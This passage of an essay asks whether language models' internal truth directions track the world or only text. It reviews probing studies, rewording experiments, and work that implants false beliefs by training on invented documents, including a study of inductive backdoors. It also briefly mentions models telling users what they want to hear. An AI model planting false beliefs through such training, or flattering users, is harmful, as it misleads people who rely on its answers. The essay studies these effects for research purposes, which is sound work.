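where *μ* is an average, *τ* is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and *p* is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector *t*_G is a general truth direction, and *t*_P is a direction whose meaning flips with negation. Among plain statements, true and false differ by 2(*t*_G + *t*_P), so a probe trained on them follows *t*_G + *t*_P. Among negated statements, they differ by 2(*t*_G − *t*_P). The probe therefore scores true negated statements above false ones by

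2(*t*_G + *t*_P) · (*t*_G − *t*_P) = 2(|*t*_G|² − |*t*_P|²),

which is negative whenever *t*_P is longer than *t*_G. Training on both kinds of statement cancels *t*_P, which would explain why that probe did so well on the negated Spanish words.

A single truth direction also works less well when the model lacks the facts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compares it with a full linear probe in small models and finds that the gap between them grows with the share of facts the model cannot produce.

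It is less clear what the general direction tracks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in ethics or in fiction. The probes generalised well across most of these areas, but failed on some kinds of lying, including telling users what they want to hear. Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street according to the stories, though he never existed. If a direction learned from ordinary facts also picks out statements like this one, it tracks something like correctness by the relevant standard, which for Holmes is a set of texts. That would be a reason not to equate a "truth direction" with a match to the world, but it would not make the states for ordinary facts any less about the world, since a reader can also judge both kinds of sentence correct without believing that Holmes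 was real.

### Unfamiliar wording

A fact about Cairo stays the same when someone misspells the sentence that states it. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether the internal difference between true and false statements survives such changes. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements from four datasets, negated them, translated them into French and Spanish, or rearranged them in the manner of the *Star Wars* character Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They measured how unfamiliar the result was to the model by its perplexity,

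exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log P(*u*ᵢ | earlier tokens)),

which is high when the model gives low probabilities to the *N* tokens *u*₁, …, *u*_N.

Because a new probe was trained on each altered set of statements, a drop in accuracy would mean that the difference between true and false had become harder to find, and not only that an old probe had failed on new material. On simple statements, the probes for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters started with an AUROC of at least 0.96, which fell steadily as the wording became less familiar. Most of the ten models studied declined at similar rates, though one small Gemma model hardly declined and the largest Llama declined most steeply. For the 8-billion model, the decline was about as steep for questions it answered correctly. Translation lowered the probes' performance more than typos did, although it did not make the text less predictable for the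 model.

Negating the simple statements barely reduced the non-linear probes' performance. The models' states therefore still separate true sentences from false ones when the sentences contain "not", and Haller and colleagues conclude that the trained probe caused the failure Levinstein and Herrmann found.

Haller and colleagues take the other results to show that models' knowledge is shallow and depends on resemblance to the training text. The results are good evidence against a single store of facts that works equally well however someone phrases a statement, but weaker evidence that the models' states are about text. Someone with poor French may be unable to tell whether a French sentence about Cairo is true, but her beliefs about Cairo are still about the city. Heavy typos can also prevent a model from identifying the claim in a sentence, which it must do before it can judge whether the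 claim is true.

### Training on invented documents

Adding negations or typos changes only the test sentences. Researchers can run a more direct experiment by changing the training text while the world stays the same. They generate many documents that treat a false claim as true, train an existing model on them, and check how the model then uses the claim.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Stewart Slocum and colleagues implanted false claims in a language model. They tested whether the model applied a claim to questions several steps removed from it and kept to the claim when challenged, and whether linear probes could distinguish the claim from what the model had learned in ordinary training. The implanted claims often behaved much like genuine knowledge, but those that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were often brittle, and the model represented them differently from genuine knowledge.

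In *Social Priors* (2026), researchers trained versions of Qwen3-32B on texts that describe AI users in different ways, which gave four rival "worlds". They probed these versions with a truth direction they had fitted to the original model, using statements about cities and Spanish words and the negations of both. They left the direction unchanged, so it could not have adapted to the implanted claims. In all 15 trained models it still separated ordinary true and false statements, with an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00.

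The researchers then scored claims from the four worlds, and their negations, along this direction. In all 12 cases where they could run this check, negation lowered the scores of claims from the model's own world and raised the scores of claims from the other three. If the scores had reflected only how familiar the vocabulary was, a claim from the model's own world and its negation would both have scored highly. The models apparently treated what they had read about AI users in the same way as facts about cities.

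When the text changes and the world does not, the model's states follow the text. This doesn't show that the states are about the text, because a person's beliefs about the world can depend on text in the same way. If someone who knows Cairo only from books reads a forged atlas that puts the city at 40 degrees north, she will believe it is there. Her belief depends entirely on the atlas, but it is about Cairo, since it is false and a belief about what the atlas shows would be true.

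A model's resistance to implausible claims doesn't settle whether its world model is about the world or only about text, either. The same reader would probably reject an atlas that put Cairo in Norway, because it would conflict with so much else she had read. A model that handles a claim differently because it conflicts with basic knowledge may likewise be checking text against other text.

### An unnamed city

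The opposite kind of case involves a fact that the new training text never states. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on the distances between known cities and a city that appeared only under a code name, such as "City 50337". The model could then name the city and answer questions about it, such as which country it is in, without having the distances in its prompt or writing out any reasoning.

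Suppose a city is about 3,500 kilometres from London, 3,500 from Nairobi and 4,400 from Delhi. The distances from London and Nairobi leave two possible places, one on each side of the line between them. Only one of these, Cairo, is the right distance from Delhi. Each training sentence gives only one distance, so to identify the city the model has to combine the distances from separate sentences with what it already knew about where the other cities are.

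The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. Ordinary text also contains many distances between large cities, so the model might have succeeded by matching the new figures to ones it had already read, without working out a position. That explanation can't apply to the network that Xia and colleagues trained on invented places, whose positions appeared in no other text. Together, these experiments are good evidence that models can infer locations that their text does not state.

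In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to give outdated names for bird species. None of the training examples stated a date, but the model began to behave as though it were the nineteenth century, even in conversations that had nothing to do with birds. For example, it cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

In both experiments, the model inferred something beyond the wording that would explain it. The unnamed city was real, so that inference was true of the world. The inference from the bird names was a sensible guess about when someone would write them, but it was wrong about the present. The models received all their evidence as text and had no other way to check whether its source was what it seemed. If Treutlein and colleagues had calculated their distances from an empty spot in the desert, a model might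 have inferred a position there too.

### Being wrong about Cairo

Whether a model's answer is wrong depends on what it is checked against. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that reads a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. This is correct about the real world but a mistake according to the passage. They propose that every test should specify its "reference world", what the model can see of that world, and which source prevails if sources conflict.

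This is a sensible rule for scoring answers, but we can't use it to determine what an internal state is about, because the people who design the test choose the reference world. If we scored a thermometer by how well it predicts ice-cream sales, its reading would still be about temperature.

A state in a language model can fail to give Cairo's true latitude in two ways. A model trained on forged atlases may have a state that wrongly places the city at 40 degrees north. Another state may record only that the word "Cairo" often appears with the number 40. Because this second state does not concern the city's position, it is not wrong about it, and it would be an accurate record of the forged text.

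Experiments can help tell these apart because latitude affects other facts about a place. The shortest day of the year lasts about ten hours at 30 degrees north and a little over nine at 40. Training on the forged atlases should therefore change the model's answers about winter daylight, climate and the height of the Pole Star if its state works as a position, but not if it has only learned to print "40". Slocum and colleagues tested for this kind of difference by asking questions several steps removed from the implanted claim.

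If all the answers change together, a sceptic can still say that the state gives Cairo's position according to the text, and so is not mistaken. But the sceptic then has to say which text sets the standard. The most probable wording cannot set it, because truth probes work on negated statements whose true versions are less probable. Nor can the training data as a whole, because the forged atlases contradict the older ones. The natural answer is reliable texts, but a text about latitudes is reliable if it is right about where cities are, so the standard is still the world.

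The sceptic can avoid this by defining reliable texts as those that agree with most other careful texts, without mentioning the world. This position is consistent, but it implies that if every careful text gave the same wrong latitude for Cairo, a model that repeated it would have made no error, even if an aircraft that relied on its answer missed the city.

The pilot would call the answer wrong, but that only shows which standard the pilot uses. According to theories that base a state's content on its history or function, the standard for whether the state is correct depends on how the model acquired it. If a model was trained only to predict text, the case that its state is about the world therefore has to rest on the fact that people measured Cairo's position and wrote it down.
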